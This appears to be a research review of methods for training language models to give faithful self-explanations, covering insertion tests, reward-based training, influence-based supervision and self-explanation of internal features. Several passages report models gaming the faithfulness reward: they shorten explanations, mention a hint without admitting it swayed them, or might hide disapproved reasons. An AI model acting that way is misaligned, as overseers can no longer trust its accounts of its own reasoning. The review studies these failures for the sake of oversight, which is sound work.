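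Suppose the insertion flipped the verdict and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each explanation that mentions the insertion gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If the insertion had not changed the verdict, the signs would be reversed. If none of the 16 mentioned it, all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that input. The method can therefore reinforce mentions only where the model already makes some.

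### Predicting a flip without disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues first used supervised training to check whether the models could learn to recognise influence. Each model saw the original and altered inputs and learned to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the insertion changed its verdict. On new examples from the same datasets, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's answers and the truth reached 0.552 for random words and 0.592 for opinions. Llama3.1-8B's correlation was as high as 0.667, although the paper's table and text differ on which training produced that figure. On the held-out datasets, Qwen3-8B's correlations were only 0.115 for random words and 0.132 for opinions.

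When the researchers asked these models to explain their verdicts, the explanations did not mention the influences the models could now detect, and often included a generic claim that the word had no effect. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between the flaws a model could recognise and those it included in its critiques. The result isn't very surprising, since the training rewarded one-word answers to a different question. But it shows that a network can hold information about what drives its verdicts without using it in its explanations, even when both tasks share every weight.

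Reinforcement learning changed the explanations. The table shows Phi-CCT on new examples from the training datasets and on the held-out datasets, before and after training on the same kind of insertion. The last column shows the score on the training datasets after training on the other kind.

| Insertion and model | Training datasets | Held-out datasets | After training on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
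| Random words, Llama3.1-8B | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 | 0.178 |
| Random words, Qwen3-8B | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 | 0.208 |
| Opinions, Llama3.1-8B | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 | 0.057 |
| Opinions, Qwen3-8B | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 | 0.069 |

If a model mentions half of all insertions, a score of 0.664 means it mentions about 83% of the influential ones and 17% of the others. Before training, the two rates would have been almost equal.

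The benefit carried over to new datasets only for opinions, and strongly only in Qwen3-8B. For random words, the held-out scores stayed close to zero. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. It was clearest in Llama3.1-8B, which scored 0.178 on random words after training on opinions, up from 0.048. Cheah and colleagues take this as a hint that the model had learned a general rule of disclosing what influenced it, because random words are harder to learn and a model trained on them can't simply memorise a phrase. That argument applies to models trained on random words and tested on opinions, but the paper's table shows the improvement in a model trained on opinions and tested on random words.

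### What earns the reward

The researchers looked for two ways the models might have gained reward without becoming more faithful. A model could copy large parts of the input to ensure that it mentioned the insertion, but the overlap between explanations and inputs did not rise significantly when the model correctly mentioned an influential insertion. A model could also write less to avoid mentioning harmless words, and the explanations did become shorter, especially those that didn't mention an insertion. Cheah and colleagues call this a risk-averse strategy and warn that it may leave out context a person needs.

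These checks don't rule out that, for opinions, the models learned simply to mention the colleague whenever the verdict matches the colleague's answer. The suggested answer is always wrong, so a model that gives it has often been swayed. The rule fails when the model would have chosen that answer anyway, but a model following it could still earn much of the reward. It requires no knowledge of how the model decided, because the input contains the opinion and the model receives its verdict before explaining it. No such rule works for a random word like "tutorially", which doesn't suggest any answer. That might be why the models learned to disclose opinions, but not random words, on new datasets. Cheah and colleagues did not compare their models with this simple rule.

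Their sample outputs also show that an explanation can mention a hint without admitting that it changed the verdict. One question asked whether a bicyclist riding down the road is fixing his bike. Without a hint, Qwen3-8B answered "no". After reading that a colleague favoured option C, "maybe", it switched to that answer. The model trained on opinions explained that the text gives no information about fixing the bike, and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned the full reward, although a reader would learn only that the colleague's answer was there and that the model agreed with it, not that the verdict depended on it.

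In another example, Llama3.1-8B gave the same answer with and without a hint from the user's family. A version trained on random words then argued in its explanation that "the most logical answer is actually" a different one. The explanation did not match the verdict, but it too earned the full reward, because the hint had no influence and the explanation did not mention it.

The program that detects mentions makes mistakes. When the researchers inserted "smilingly" into an e-SNLI pair, Qwen3-8B changed its verdict. The original model explained that the hypothesis "introduces the idea of smiling", which the premise doesn't mention. This describes well what the insertion changed, but the program did not count it as a mention, so the explanation received no reward. Training with this reward may therefore partly teach a model to repeat the exact inserted word.

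Training on explanations can also change the verdicts, since the same weights produce both. Cheah and colleagues recorded influence only once, from the original model, so a word that had flipped the original model's verdict might no longer flip the trained model's. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from verdicts shifting towards these records rather than from better disclosure. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's verdicts or the original's. It does not report whether the verdicts became less accurate, or what people thought of the explanations.

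### Explanations built from measured influence

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, which trains models to name the word that most influenced their verdict, takes the supervised route. For a word w in an input x, with ŷ as the model's verdict, the researchers measured influence by

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

where a neutral marker takes the word's place. They used Tulu-2, a pair of Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of tweets, e-SNLI's sentence pairs and news topics. Each model learned one of three formats: naming the word, blanking it out of the input, or replacing it so that the verdict would flip.

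*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) measured faithfulness as the share of explanations for which editing the input accordingly flipped the verdict. The table gives the results for naming the most important word.

| Model and task | Before training | Trained on correct labels only | Trained on constructed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tweets | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.300 |
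| 7B, sentence pairs | 0.199 | 0.161 | 0.457 |
| 7B, news | 0.248 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| 13B, tweets | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.255 |
| 13B, sentence pairs | 0.177 | 0.182 | 0.299 |
| 13B, news | 0.185 | 0.099 | 0.281 |

Across all three formats, the constructed explanations raised faithfulness in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and format. Training on correct labels alone raised it in six, by at most 0.038, and lowered it in the other 12. Learning to give better verdicts therefore did not generally make the models' explanations more faithful.

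Often no single word decides the verdict, so even a good explanation can score low. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, the constructed explanations used in training scored only 0.342 for the 7B model, so training had brought the model, at 0.300, most of the way to that level.

Faithfulness also improved in formats that a model had not practised. A model trained to name the word that supported its verdict became better at changing the sentence to flip that verdict. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* had proposed this kind of test because success in a new format would be evidence of a general ability. The transfer is more encouraging than Cheah and colleagues' weak transfer between kinds of insertion, but it's also a smaller step, because all three formats depend on finding the same influential word and the answer is always in the input.

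### Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

Neither of these training experiments shows that the model used information about its own workings. It might have learned which words generally sway language models, and another model could learn that from the same examples. If a separate network could learn to explain the verdicts equally well, a joint model's shared weights would give it no advantage.

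Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made the comparison directly. They took Llama-3.1-8B as the target and trained several models, including a copy of the target, to explain it. The loss is

L = −E[log p(T(M, q) | q)]

where M is the target, q is a question about it, T(M, q) is the answer that the researchers obtained by measurement, and E is the average over questions. This has the same form as the usual loss on human explanations, but the text to imitate now comes from the target's measured behaviour, so two models that reach the same verdicts for different reasons can require different explanations.

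Most of their published detail concerns features, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to a certain kind of input. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be described as "city names". The explainer receives the feature as a vector in place of a word and writes the description. A language model scored how closely each description matched a known one. The researchers also tested the explainers on complete activations, which were unlike the training examples, and measured how well the descriptions predicted what the activations responded to. Both scores are out of 100.

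| Explainer | Match with known descriptions | Prediction for complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained further to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The copy did much better than Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama, particularly on complete activations. Reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5 and 38.9, so both other models did worse than this baseline on complete activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals.

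But the target's predecessor did about as well as the target. The advantage seems to come from having internal representations similar to the target's, which a model can have without being the target. The larger Llama's vectors have a different length, so it needed an extra layer to translate the target's vectors into its own. When Li and colleagues trained this layer in advance to align the two sets of vectors, the larger Llama's score on complete activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. So some of the copy's advantage comes from being able to use the target's vectors without translation.

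A joint model's explanation usually starts from text, with no such vector to read. Another of Li and colleagues' tasks is closer to that situation: the explainer reads a question containing a hint and predicts whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. They report that models had an advantage in explaining themselves on this task too. Mayne and colleagues' comparison suggests that such an advantage may be small for ordinary explanations, since explanations by models from other families gave readers most of the benefit.

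The copy is also not quite a joint model, because Li and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed only the explainer's weights. After training, the two were separate networks with a common origin. This prevents verdicts from drifting during training, but the explanations describe the original model and may no longer be true of the explainer. Developers who wanted the benefit in practice could keep both networks, but they would have to store two models and give up sharing weights, keeping only the similarity that sharing provides.

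### What a mention leaves out

The insertion tests cover only what the tester inserts, usually a single adjective or adverb. A model that scores well may still fail to disclose the influence of a noun, a name or the order of the answers. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the verdict, adding another doesn't change the verdict, so the test records no influence even if the model relies on both. Siegel and colleagues also note that an explanation can call the inserted word irrelevant and still count as mentioning it.

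Training on these measures could widen the gap between the tested cases and the rest. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, because those are the words testers insert. If the training also rewarded explanations that people like, the model might learn to be faithful except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. Cheah and colleagues therefore present their reward as one part of oversight, alongside separate tests and methods for examining the network's internals.

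Even an explanation that mentions the right word may misstate its role. Suppose the invented model that treats "outdoors" as a cue for entailment is given the premise "A boy climbs a tree in a park" and the hypothesis "A boy sits still", and correctly answers "contradiction". A tester adds "outdoors" to the hypothesis, the verdict changes to "entailment", and the model explains, "The boy is in a park, which is outdoors." The added word influenced the verdict and the explanation mentions it, so Cheah and colleagues' reward would be 1. But the park did not affect the verdict, and the model would have given the same answer if the premise had put the boy in a kitchen. To discover this, the tester would also have to change the premise, but the reward depends only on the inserted word.
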